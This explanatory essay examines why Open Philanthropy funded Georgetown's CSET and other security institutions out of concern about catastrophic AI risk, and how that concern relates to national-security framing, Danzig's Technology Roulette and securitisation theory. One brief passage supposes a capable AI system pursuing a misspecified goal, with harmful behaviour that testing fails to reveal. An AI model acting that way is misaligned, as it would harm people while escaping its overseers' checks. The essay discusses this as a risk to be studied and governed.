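# National-security framing and catastrophic-risk concerns in AI policy work funded by effective altruists

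## The funder, the think tank and the two vocabularies

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, DC. Its researchers study what artificial intelligence and other new technologies mean for national and international security, and write mainly for policymakers. CSET opened in January 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with effective altruism, and by the end of 2021 Open Philanthropy had committed about $102 million to it. Open Philanthropy funded CSET because of the risk that advanced AI might one day cause a global catastrophe, while CSET described its work in terms of national security. Much of the AI policy work that effective altruists have paid for since 2019 has likewise been funded out of concern about catastrophe and described in terms of national security.

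### Why effective altruists took up AI

The philosopher William MacAskill (2017), in *Effective Altruism*, defined effective altruism as using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and then acting on the answer. Donors who take this seriously have to compare causes as different as malaria, factory farming and pandemics, and the result depends heavily on whom they count. Many effective altruists count future generations. In *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, Holden Karnofsky (2014) described a popular idea in the movement, that most of the people a donor can help do not exist yet. If that is right, the harm from an event that ended civilisation or permanently changed its course for the worse would go far beyond the immediate deaths, and slightly reducing the odds of such an event could do a great deal of good.

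Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion. Its staff choose causes by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how much a philanthropist could do about it.

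Open Philanthropy began to support AI safety work in 2015 and made AI a major priority the next year. Karnofsky set out the case in May 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the problem was enormously important and badly neglected. His main doubt was whether anyone could yet do useful work on a technology that might be more than 100 years away.

### Transformative AI and catastrophic risk

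The technology he had in mind was "transformative AI", Open Philanthropy's own term. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed test, which a system could pass in any of these ways:

- It could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives a change of that size.
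- It could do the jobs that made up most full-time work in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- It could be a technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives such a change itself.

The term is broader than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", since a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities. It also covers surveillance and weapons, which security think tanks routinely study.

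Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more. He was moderately confident in that figure, and highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. Surveys of AI researchers were consistent with his estimate, but he gave them little weight because he suspected that the respondents had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long conversations with a few technical advisers, chiefly Dario Amodei (now head of the AI company Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whom he described as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He warned that they were not a representative sample. The funder, Coefficient Giving, later acknowledged in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that its view of the timing was very contentious.

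"Catastrophic risk" had a broad meaning too. Open Philanthropy defined global catastrophic risks as those bad enough to change humanity's very long-term course for the worse, with examples ranging from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to human extinction. Some effective altruists thought that only extinction really mattered for the far future, because humanity would recover from anything less. Beckstead (2015) disagreed on behalf of the funder in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people was much more likely than one that killed everybody, and that nobody understood the sources of modern progress well enough to be sure that civilisation would regain its path afterwards. He allowed that advanced AI might be an exception, because extinction made up a larger share of the danger.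 A major war can count as a global catastrophe on this definition, and Open Philanthropy's page about catastrophic risks in general listed making major global conflicts less likely among the things a funder might try.

Karnofsky expected AI progress to have good results on the whole, but he worried about two kinds of harm that could become global catastrophes. The first was misuse of a powerful new technology by authoritarians or terrorists. The second was an accident in which a capable system pursues the goal its programmers specified rather than the one they meant. Testing might not reveal the difference because the harmful behaviour would appear only in the complexity of the real world. Institutions racing to deploy such systems might skip precautions. He did not think these dangers applied to the AI systems of 2016.

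Open Philanthropy wanted to pay for technical research, but Karnofsky also wanted institutions with strong policy expertise to consider how governments and companies should act if transformative AI seemed near. He suggested that they could start with nearer-term questions, such as the misuse of drones and surveillance. In the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), the programme officer in charge of the subject, distinguished the risk that AI systems would not do what people wanted from "strategic risks", which concern how powerful actors, most obviously governments, respond to the arrival of advanced AI.

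### Washington and AI, 2017–2019

People in Washington were becoming interested in AI for different reasons, and China was a major one. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, soon available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). According to ChinAI Archive's *The Plan*, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government wanted the core AI industry to produce 150 billion yuan of output in 2020 and 400 billion in 2025. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, called the 2030 goal attention-grabbing and pointed out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before their government set any targets.

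The US Congress created a National Security Commission on AI in 2018. The Pentagon set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and was preparing a very large cloud-computing contract to change how it stored its data. Talk of an "AI arms race" was common by 2019, when 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that Open Philanthropy also funded, interviewed Helen Toner, one of CSET's founders (Wiblin and Harris 2019, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*). Toner thought such talk premature. She had just testified before a congressional commission on China, mainly to say that AI is a broad set of methods, mostly published openly, and that officials would be wrong to treat it like a rocket or an aircraft that they could keep inside US borders. She said very few people understood machine learning and could also talk to an undersecretary of defence in that official's own terms. The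 subject was still a specialist one, and Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, recalled in *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* that the intersection of US–China relations, emerging technology and national security was not yet front-page news.

### CSET and its grants

CSET belongs to Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, and its founders chose offices next to the Capitol to be close to lawmakers. Jason Matheny, its first director, had been Assistant Director of National Intelligence and had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organisation of the US intelligence community. He also sat on the new National Security Commission on AI. His earlier career, which included many years in global health, looked more like an effective altruist's. Open Philanthropy explained its 2019 grant on a page titled *Georgetown University — Center for Security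 and Emerging Technology*, where it said it believed Matheny broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money.

Most of the senior people around Matheny came from government. William Hannas had been the lead China science and technology analyst at a CIA unit that works from open sources, Michael Sulmeyer had directed cyber policy planning at the Pentagon, and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces. Toner was the direct link to the funder, where she had been a senior research analyst. According to CSET, the centre had two employees in December 2018 and published its first papers in September 2019. Matheny left for a White House post in February 2021, and Dewey Murdick, the founding director of data science, became director that July. After three years, CSET had 53 full-time staff and, by its own count, 165 reports.

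The first grant was the largest Open Philanthropy had made at that point. Open Philanthropy added to it in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records a third award seven months later.

| Date | Amount | Period | Purpose | Funder's focus area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Five years | Launch of CSET | Potential risks from advanced AI |
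| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | Not stated | General support | Potential risks from advanced AI |
| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | Three years | General support | Potential risks from advanced AI |

The three sums total $101.92 million. When CSET announced the 2021 funding, it put the increase at $42 million, about $3 million more than the funder's figure, and the total for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million.

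### One grant, described twice

The last column of the table uses the funder's vocabulary. Open Philanthropy used that heading for work on dangers that "could plausibly reach the level of global catastrophic risks", whether through misuse, accidents or harmful effects on society (*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). It chose a security think tank partly because it worried that officials confused technological superiority with security.

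CSET instead used the vocabulary of national security. Georgetown University's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes the centre's purpose as studying the security impacts of emerging technologies, and the launch announcement, *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, promised analysis of their "national security implications". When an interviewer asked Matheny in *Q&A With Jason Matheny* what policymakers were struggling with, he began with how the United States compared with other countries in capabilities, workforce, data and hardware. He was almost dismissive of popular fears about the technology itself. He said current systems would not lead to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He was worried about how easily current systems broke, whereas Karnofsky had been concerned that future systems would be too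 capable.

The split between the funder's talk of catastrophe and the grantee's talk of security was not absolute, though. Muehlhauser (2019), in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, announced the grant on Open Philanthropy's blog in a few lines that mention neither AI nor catastrophe and link to a page with fuller reasons. CSET staff reviewed that page before it was published. In the same interview in which he played down Skynet, Matheny listed among CSET's first research questions how competing nations could avoid technological accidents and strategic miscalculation.

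Did the security language express the worry about catastrophe in other terms, replace it, or belong to a separate project that happened to have the same funder?

What CSET's founders said in 2019 gives some support to each answer. Matheny's question about accidents and miscalculation reads like a translation of the funder's concerns into national-security language, and so does Toner's remark that handling new military technologies well can make unintended wars less likely. Her example, which she had not checked against the historical record, was the railway timetables that may have helped cause the First World War. If this reading is right, CSET's research should turn out to cover the dangers that worried the funder, under other names.

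Toner also said that CSET took many of its topics from conversations with policymakers, which at the time were largely about competition between the United States and China. An institution that works this way can end up serving its audience's priorities instead of its funder's, whatever its founders intended, and the national-security framing could then replace the concern about catastrophic risk.

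The case for a separate project rests on her explanation of why CSET existed. She cited demand in Washington for better information about AI, Matheny's availability and Georgetown's willingness to host the centre, and did not mention catastrophic risk. CSET had committed to AI for only two years. She said that if AI then turned out to matter less than people expected, the centre could move to another technology, such as quantum computing or hypersonic weapons. A body set up solely to reduce the risks of transformative AI would not have had that option. Open Philanthropy could still have had good reason to fund CSET, so that there would be informed people near the government before transformative AI arrived, but then catastrophic risk would have been the funder's concern and only incidentally CSET's.

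## Security is not the same as technological superiority

Open Philanthropy argued that one institution could serve both its own concern about catastrophe and the U.S. government's interest in national security. It took the argument from Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton. Danzig argued that a military can be well ahead of its rivals in technology and still be in danger, because its own machines may fail or interact with other machines in ways nobody planned. If he was right, an official who cared only about American security had reason to worry about some of the same things as a funder who cared about humanity's long-term future.

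### Why armed forces want to be ahead

American defence planners have good reasons to value a technological lead. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States developed precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors to hold off massed Soviet tanks without threatening nuclear war. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* credits these weapons with the speed of the 1991 Gulf War, in which the coalition's ground campaign lasted 100 hours.

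By the 2010s people worried that this lead was shrinking. *Game Changers* (Brimley, FitzGerald and Sayler 2013) urged the United States to "redouble its focus on sustaining technological dominance". The report was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank. CNAS (2020) later cautioned that technology alone rarely decides a war and that armies also need the right organisation and training. That caution was about how to win, whereas Danzig asked what could go wrong for a country that stayed ahead.

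### Danzig's argument

He gave his answer in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), which he wrote for the national-security community. He accepted that the US military had strong reasons to seek superiority and did not ask it to stop.

Danzig started from the view that AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems are complex, opaque, new and constantly interacting with other systems. Experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems led him to expect accidents, sabotage and what he called "emergent effects", which are properties of a whole system that none of its parts has on its own. His example was the First World War, which he saw as an emergent consequence of how states had adapted to new technology. Toner's railway timetables are another example.

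Danzig answered the usual defence of superiority, that it deters enemies, by arguing that deterrence works only on people who are considering an attack. It does nothing about a software fault. The Arms Control Association describes a Cold War example from Jimmy Carter's presidency, when computers at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, reported one night that 2,200 Soviet missiles were incoming. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was about a minute from calling the president to recommend nuclear retaliation when he heard that it was a false alarm. Software that simulated a Soviet attack had somehow got into the live warning system, a mistake that no amount of American firepower could have prevented. Advanced equipment can also fail in trivial ways. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) recounts how eight F-22 fighters lost their navigation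 and some of their communications in 2007 because of a software fault that appeared when they crossed the international date line.

Danzig then argued that progress towards superiority should be expected to increase the risk of losing control, because other countries soon copy a new military technology and will probably spend less than the United States on making it safe. Their systems also interact more often as more armed forces adopt the technology. As Reichberg (2024) summarises in *Risks of Weaponry Integrated with Artificial Intelligence*, Danzig compared cyber and AI tools to biological weapons because they can spread through the digital world and harm friends as well as enemies.

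This is the most contestable step, because it assumes that American innovation substantially affects how fast other countries innovate. If China or Russia would build the same systems anyway, American restraint would reduce risk much less than Danzig's reasoning suggests. He conceded that nobody could reliably estimate the risks.

Richard Danzig had little faith in the standard safeguard of keeping "humans in the loop", which requires a person to approve what a machine proposes. Years later, in ChinaTalk's July 2025 interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he explained why, using the example of a president who has 30 minutes to respond to a nuclear attack. The president would depend on satellites and computer models that he was unlikely to understand, and they would have largely shaped the decision before he made it. The best-known counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer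 who in 1983 refused to pass on a newly installed system's false warning of an American launch. Petrov's judgement mattered, but he had time to use it, and faster systems may leave people less time.

Since Danzig saw no way to eliminate these risks, he recommended ways to live with them. The armed forces should plan for accidents with some of the energy they put into planning for attacks. Engineers should design systems from the start to limit the damage from failures and recover quickly, because the insecurity of digital networks had shown how expensive it is to add protection later. His most demanding proposal was that the United States help its opponents keep control of their own technology, since a pathogen or an AI system that another country released by accident could harm Americans too. This help would include shared reporting systems, joint contingency plans, norms and treaties.

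### How Open Philanthropy used the argument

Open Philanthropy funded Danzig's report with a grant in August 2017, and later gave CNAS another $400,352 so that he could take its ideas to US officials and to security leaders abroad. It classed the money under global catastrophic risks. When it cited the report in 2019 to justify funding CSET, it included a footnote that mentioned only the money for outreach. The citation is good evidence of what Open Philanthropy believed, but the report is not independent support for that belief because Open Philanthropy paid for it.

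The report reached its intended audience. According to CNAS's *"Technology Roulette" Report Launch* (2018), speakers at the launch included James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and officials from IARPA and its Pentagon counterpart, DARPA. The report also reached readers concerned mainly with catastrophe; *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites it.

In explaining the CSET grant, Open Philanthropy said it shared Danzig's view that the national-security and foreign-policy communities were often "overly focused on technological superiority". It put some of the most important risks from advanced AI in his categories of accidents and emergent effects. The emergent effects included arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a state attacks early because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. Open Philanthropy thought a single-minded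 pursuit of superiority could make these risks much worse, and that well-informed officials who took them seriously could do a lot to reduce them.

The diagnosis is plausible, but the remedy assumes that officials neglect accidents because nobody has advised them well. They might instead do so because their careers and budgets depend on staying ahead, in which case better advice would change less. Open Philanthropy listed three goals for CSET, which were to assess technology around the world, with particular attention to countries of interest to US policymakers, to write for those policymakers, and to train people for policy jobs. None mentions accidents or emergent effects, so the goals do not show which explanation is right.

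Open Philanthropy worried that CSET might bring on premature regulation by drawing attention to AI. Its list of reservations left out the possibility that the same attention would lead officials to pursue technological superiority harder, although it had just called that pursuit dangerous.

Danzig's concerns also overlap only partly with the funder's. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser described a worst case in which fairly narrow AI systems automate parts of American and Russian nuclear command and cause an unintended war. Such an accident would be a catastrophe by any definition, but Muehlhauser called the scenario very unlikely and added that it might not be typical of the risks his employer would concentrate on. Karnofsky's other fear, of a highly capable system that pursues the wrong goal, fits less well in a report about the hazards of military equipment.

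### Three meanings of "security framing"

Critics and defenders of security framing often mean different things by the phrase, which can refer to choosing an audience, describing a risk in that audience's terms, or adopting its goals.

Choosing an audience decides only whom a researcher addresses, and the same findings can be presented to the Pentagon and to a medical association. Danzig, for example, wrote for security officials but said that his conclusions should apply to all discussion of dangerous new technologies.

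Translating concerns about catastrophic AI risk into security language is meant to change the words but keep the substance. Teddy Collins, who worked at the AI company DeepMind and then in the Biden White House, told ChinaTalk that a huge part of his government job was explaining Silicon Valley's language to security policymakers, and theirs to Silicon Valley. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) is a written example of such translation. It groups advanced AI with nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research as "security-critical" sectors because the worst accidents or attacks in each could quickly kill at least thousands of people. Officials can grasp that scale at once because the attacks of 11 September 2001 were on it. But some of the original concern is lost, since a policy that suits a disaster with thousands of deaths may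 be too weak for the global catastrophes that worried Open Philanthropy.

Someone who adopts the audience's goals goes further and treats American advantage as the thing to secure. *Game Changers* does this openly, as one would expect from defence analysts. A funder worried about catastrophe would concede much more by doing the same, because it regards advantage as useful only when it makes a catastrophe less likely.

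### Securitisation

In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of how issues become security issues. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they kept the traditional idea that security is about survival, but studied how people construct a military, environmental, economic, societal or political issue as a matter of life and death. They called this process "securitisation" and regarded it as a speech act, meaning that the speaker does something by saying the words. E-International Relations quotes their comparison with betting, promising and naming a ship.

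A speaker cannot securitise an issue alone. In a later definition that Stritzel (2007) quotes, Buzan and Wæver said that securitisation succeeds when a political community comes to understand something as an existential threat to an object it values, which makes it possible to call for "urgent and exceptional measures".

Of the three meanings above, securitisation best describes adopting an audience's goals, specifically when the goal is the state's survival against a rival. Choosing an audience involves no claim about survival. Translation may involve one, but it doesn't have to. Danzig, for example, asked for better engineering, contingency planning and treaties, which are ordinary government business.

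An argument can securitise AI without using the Pentagon's vocabulary. In 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety issued a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is also a claim about survival, but of humanity rather than the state. E-International Relations suggests asking whose security is at stake, what threatens it and who is supposed to provide it. Danzig saw both the United States and its opponents as at risk from technology that none of them fully controlled, and thought they would have to deal with it partly together. In an arms-race account, the United States is at risk from China and has to protect itself by winning the race.

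### Three papers and two readers

These distinctions are harder to apply to a real policy paper than to state. One test is to ask whether a reader who fears a global catastrophe and a reader who fears losing to China would draw the same policy from the paper. The three papers below are invented, but Muehlhauser's list of helpful AI governance work included research on each of their broad subjects: how to gain assurance that AI systems will work, semiconductor supply chains, and international cooperation.

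Suppose a paper shows that the image classifiers a military uses to identify vehicles are brittle, so that snow or a strip of tape can make one mistake a bus for a tank. Both readers would want more testing, because a weapon that picks the wrong target is dangerous and useless. They would disagree about what to do when testing is slow. Reichberg reports an estimate by the head of a Norwegian defence company that testing an advanced military system can take upwards of eight years. If a rival seemed likely to field its own version in three, the reader who fears losing would be tempted to cut the tests short, while the other would see a reason to negotiate. They might also disagree about secrecy. Reichberg cites a proposal by Mitt Regan and Jovana Davidovic that states publish their testing criteria, so that others can see they will not be at a disadvantage if they test carefully too. Someone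 who hoped to exploit the enemy's brittle classifiers would be less willing to help improve them.

A paper on keeping a lead in chips is a harder case. If it recommended restricting exports of the machines that make the most advanced processors, a reader who fears losing would agree immediately. A reader who fears catastrophe might agree too, and could cite Danzig's warning that dangerous technology would spread to states with lower safety standards. A lead could also give the country in front time to be careful. But restrictions might convince China that it was in a race and should hurry. Paul Scharre, who hosted the launch of Danzig's report, argued in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

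Even if both readers supported the restrictions, they would disagree about what the technological lead was for. One would give up some of it to be more cautious when a dangerous system was near, while the other would try to extend it. A paper that recommends the lead without stating its purpose can satisfy both readers for years, and nobody would know which policy it supported until that choice had to be made.

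The third paper proposes a direct line to Beijing for incidents involving AI. This proposal is the closest to Danzig's own recommendations, and the reader who fears catastrophe would welcome it. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, names an accident at sea as one of the most likely triggers of a war between the United States and China. Danzig gave ChinaTalk the example of a cyberattack launched by an AI system, where the victim might be unable to tell whether it was deliberate, a malfunction or something like a lab leak. The reader who fears losing does not want an accidental war either, which is why Reichberg thinks rival states could agree on safety. But this reader might object that the line would reveal too much about American systems, or that Beijing would demand concessions for using it. Both readers would probably support some form of the line but disagree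 about how much to disclose.

The readers agree on much, especially testing and avoiding accidental war. They disagree when safety requires a delay or disclosure that a rival could exploit. To serve the funder's purpose, an institution would have to say what it recommends in those cases. Whether CSET did so has to be judged from its publications.

### "Lead safely"

The main objection to this approach is that an audience focused on rivalry will hear "lead safely" as "lead". Danzig had to open by acknowledging the case for superiority, or his readers might have stopped reading. An official could accept that opening, approve a larger AI budget and leave someone else to deal with the risk of accidents.

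Danzig has described how this could happen. He told ChinaTalk that bureaucracies inherently favor some concerns over others. The Army cares about land warfare and the Navy about the sea, so cyber warfare, which has no service of its own, gets too little money and too few promotions. His reasoning applies at least as well to accidents, which also have no service of their own. His emphasis has shifted since 2018, when he warned of the risks that come with superiority. In 2025 he still feared that states would misread accidents, but he mostly urged the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, because whoever first used it to find software flaws would have a large but short-lived advantage.

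Audiences can easily read a list of AI's dangers as a list of capabilities worth acquiring, and a recent Senate subcommittee hearing gives a small example. Mitre (2025) testified there on behalf of the research organisation RAND, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. The Washington Times (2025) led its report with the possibility of AI "wonder weapons" in cyberspace. This is weak evidence of distortion, since Mitre himself had opened with a striking military scenario, an AI model equal to a million top programmers.

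The reply is that nobody else could change this audience's mind. Armed forces will go on adopting AI whatever philanthropists think of it, and security officials decide how carefully they do so. Those officials are more likely to listen to a former Navy secretary than to a campaigner who thinks they should not have the technology at all. Danzig had already done this kind of persuading in the 1990s, when, as Under Secretary of the Navy, he pressed the Joint Staff to pay more attention to biological warfare and to vaccinate some troops against anthrax. Some officers preferred to wait for one vaccine against every biological threat. Danzig brought in Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, who told them such a vaccine was a fantasy, and the effort succeeded.

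The anthrax case supports the reply only partly. Danzig was asking the military to do more to protect itself from an enemy's weapons, which it already regarded as its job. An insider who wanted it to delay a weapon of its own, or to help an opponent make a system safer, would have to argue against its purpose. Credibility might get such an adviser a hearing, but the adviser would still have to be willing to risk it on an unwelcome recommendation.

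## Building capacity before there were policies to ask for

Open Philanthropy had no list of policies for CSET to promote when it paid for the centre's launch, and it still had none nearly two years later. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its AI governance grantmaking, explained why in December 2020, in the same post that described a nuclear war started by automated command systems. He used "governance" to mean the norms, laws, politics and institutions, in companies as well as governments, that affect what AI does to society. He knew of very few changes to any of these that would clearly make transformative AI turn out better. Open Philanthropy therefore concentrated on people and institutions that might be useful once somebody had worked out what to ask for.

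### The Nunn–Lugar precedent

Muehlhauser began with a success from 1991. As the Soviet Union broke up, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, over 600 metric tons of fissile material and more than a million people working at nuclear facilities, many of them in serious financial trouble. Dick Cheney, then the US defence secretary, estimated that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their weapons, they could lose as many as 250.

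The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on preventing proliferation, for which Ash Carter and his co-authors wrote the report *Soviet Nuclear Fission*. Shortly before it came out, Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Nunn later recalled that the report had an "astounding effect" and that he and Lugar had built a consensus among their colleagues within three or four weeks. The resulting law, usually called the Nunn–Lugar Act, provided hundreds of millions of dollars to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their arsenals. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

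This story would appeal to a foundation because two philanthropies paid for some research, and the US government then spent far more than they could have on reducing a catastrophic risk. Muehlhauser used the example only to show that governing a technology can have a very large effect. He added that he was not comparing AI to loose nuclear weapons or suggesting that AI arms control was urgent.

The foundations may deserve less credit than the short version gives them. In a footnote, Muehlhauser quoted Carter's account, written with William Perry, in which Nunn, Lugar and their aides were already working on a similar scheme. Carter stayed after the meeting to draft the legislation with three of the aides. The report probably helped the law pass sooner and more easily, but the senators might well have written one without it.

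The precedent also differs in a way that matters for CSET, because Open Philanthropy did not know in 2020 what it wanted Congress to do about AI. Carter knew what he wanted the senators to do, and few people in Washington saw any benefit in unguarded warheads. The case does support having experts in place early, since Carter's group could not have briefed anyone in time if it had started learning about Soviet command systems after the crisis began.

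### Intermediate goals and sign uncertainty

Muehlhauser used "intermediate goal" to mean something a funder might pursue because achieving it would improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI. One candidate was tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce the risk of catastrophe or might increase it by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Another was faster AI progress. The resulting economic growth might make politics less of a fight over fixed resources, but there would be less time to develop and test safeguards.

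These goals might be hard to achieve, and he also did not know whether achieving them would do good or harm. He called this second problem "sign uncertainty", after the plus or minus sign in front of a number. He had met it more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other areas, such as its grants for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend.

A footnote to the post uses two imaginary grants of $1 million each to show how sign uncertainty raises the cost of expected benefits. The first grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each expected unit costs $25,000. The second also has a 40% chance of producing 100 units, but it has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 40% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value is 40 − 20 =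 20 units, so the cost per expected unit doubles to $50,000, although the grant is still twice as likely to help as to hurt.

The third row of the table below is an added illustration, not one of Muehlhauser's. It keeps the 60% chance of no effect from his first grant but divides the remaining 40% between benefit and harm.

| $1 million grant | No effect | 100 units of benefit | 100 units of harm | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
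|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser's first | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| Muehlhauser's second | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |
| Further illustration | 60% | 25% | 15% | 10 units | $100,000 |

The first and third grants are equally likely to change something, but each unit of benefit costs four times as much with the third. In general, if the chance of benefit is *p* and the chance of an equally large harm is *q*, the expected benefit is 100 × (*p* − *q*), which falls to zero as *p* and *q* become equal.

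This matters more to Open Philanthropy than to a cautious foundation because Open Philanthropy practises what it calls "hits-based giving", in which a few very successful grants are supposed to make up for many that achieve nothing. Those failures lose only the money, whereas a harmful grant also cancels out some of the benefit from the successful ones. Open Philanthropy makes only grants that it expects to exceed some minimum benefit per dollar. If the minimum were one unit for every $40,000, only the first grant in the table would qualify. Muehlhauser wrote that uncertainty about whether a goal would do good or harm was often enough to rule it out.

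The same arithmetic explains the appeal of research. Suppose a study could predict with certainty how the third grant would turn out. Open Philanthropy would then make the grant only in the 25% of cases where it helped. It would expect 25 units of benefit instead of 10 and spend an average of $250,000 instead of $1 million, so each unit would cost $10,000 plus the price of the study. With the first grant, the same knowledge would save money but add no benefit, because there was no harm to avoid. No study of AI policy comes close to certainty, but the less a funder knows about whether its goals would do good or harm, the more it should be willing to pay to find out.

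### Where the money went

Muehlhauser said that his grantmaking tended to focus on four kinds of work:

- Research on how AI might develop, which capabilities could make it transformative, and which intermediate goals would help. His example was GovAI, a research group then at Oxford University.
- Research and advocacy for the few goals that Open Philanthropy had come to favour. One was better methods for gaining high assurance that an advanced AI system will work as intended, along with wider awareness of how hard that is.
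- Field-building, such as scholarships and career advice for capable people who wanted transformative AI to bring broad and lasting benefits.
- Training and advice for governments, companies and others, especially on "great power technology competition" and other issues likely to matter for transformative AI. His examples were CSET and the Wilson Center, which held AI seminars for congressional staff.

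So the funder saw CSET mainly as a way to inform people in power about a subject they already cared about, and less as a place for research on catastrophic risk. The phrase used for that subject, "great power technology competition", leaves open whether the advice should help the United States win the competition or make it less dangerous, and Muehlhauser did not say which he hoped for. Elsewhere in the post he praised writing on how to manage AI competition to avoid catastrophic accidents, which suggests he hoped to make it less dangerous.

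Many of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants went, like CSET's, to security institutions. Muehlhauser listed 37 grants since 2015 that it had made at least partly for the sake of AI governance. He guessed that in 22 of them, more than 90% of the money had gone to that purpose. At least nine of those 22 went to security think tanks, university security centres or consultancies, including four to CNAS. Much of the grantmaking was recent, with 17 of the 37 grants dating from 2020.

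Muehlhauser was willing to fund work on immediate and tractable issues, even by people with no interest in transformative AI, if he thought it had a decent chance of improving the eventual outcome. He thought some of this work had already helped, but presumably "by only a very small amount", and he was usually not quite sure whether the effect was positive or negative.

### Preparing for a "crunch time"

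Seven months later, Muehlhauser (2021) gave other effective altruists a franker account in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. He wrote that he had struggled to find enough good grants to spend money as quickly as he wanted. He guessed that only a few thousand people worldwide were "longtermists", who put great moral weight on the far future. The vast majority of his governance grants had therefore gone to people who, as far as he knew, did not share that outlook and might never have heard of it.

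He would have been happy to fund such people to pursue good intermediate goals, but he still could not say what those goals were. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing the question with other veterans of the field and had found very little agreement. They could not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely, and he thought there might be less consensus than a few years before. He and others had done research meant to settle such questions, without clearly improving matters. This is awkward for the argument that uncertainty makes research valuable, because that value depends on reducing the uncertainty, and several years of research had not reduced it much.

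He advised people to prepare for a period he called "AI crunch time", when people would make the most important decisions. He guessed that if it came this century, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. Many of the decisions would fall to technology and national-security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, and to leading AI companies. Someone who spent years earning credibility with them could help when the time came, even without knowing in 2021 what to recommend.

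This is the strongest version of the case for building capacity, because it does not depend on research succeeding quickly. It assumes only that the right policy will be clearer when the decision is made than it was beforehand, and that a newcomer could not gain the necessary experience and contacts in time. Both assumptions are plausible. If security officials were going to be among those deciding, the argument also explains why somebody worried about the far future would fund security expertise in particular.

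### Twelve policy ideas

By April 2023 Muehlhauser had policies to suggest. He recalled his earlier statement that it was hard to know which goals would help, wrote that much had changed since, and offered 12 ideas for the United States:

1. Control exports of the most capable AI models to any country.
2. Require security features on cutting-edge chips.
3. Track those chips, and require a licence to assemble them in large clusters.
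4. Require a licence to develop frontier models.
5. Require strict information security for frontier models, including during training.
6. Require safety testing, some of it by an independent auditor.
7. Fund particular kinds of research on aligning, understanding and evaluating AI systems.
8. Fund research on defensive information security.
9. Protect companies from antitrust law, within narrow limits, when they collaborate on safety and security.
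10. Require developers to report certain kinds of incidents.
11. Clarify developers' liability for concrete harms.
12. Create ways to shut down large computing clusters and training runs quickly.

Several of these depend on each other. For example, licences for frontier models would achieve little if a company could train one on chips the government did not know about. The list also shows how far concerns about catastrophe and security had come to overlap. Export controls, chip tracking and information security are familiar to national-security officials, but Muehlhauser's stated reason for the export controls and information security was to stop dangerous models from spreading, and he wanted the export controls to apply to everyone.

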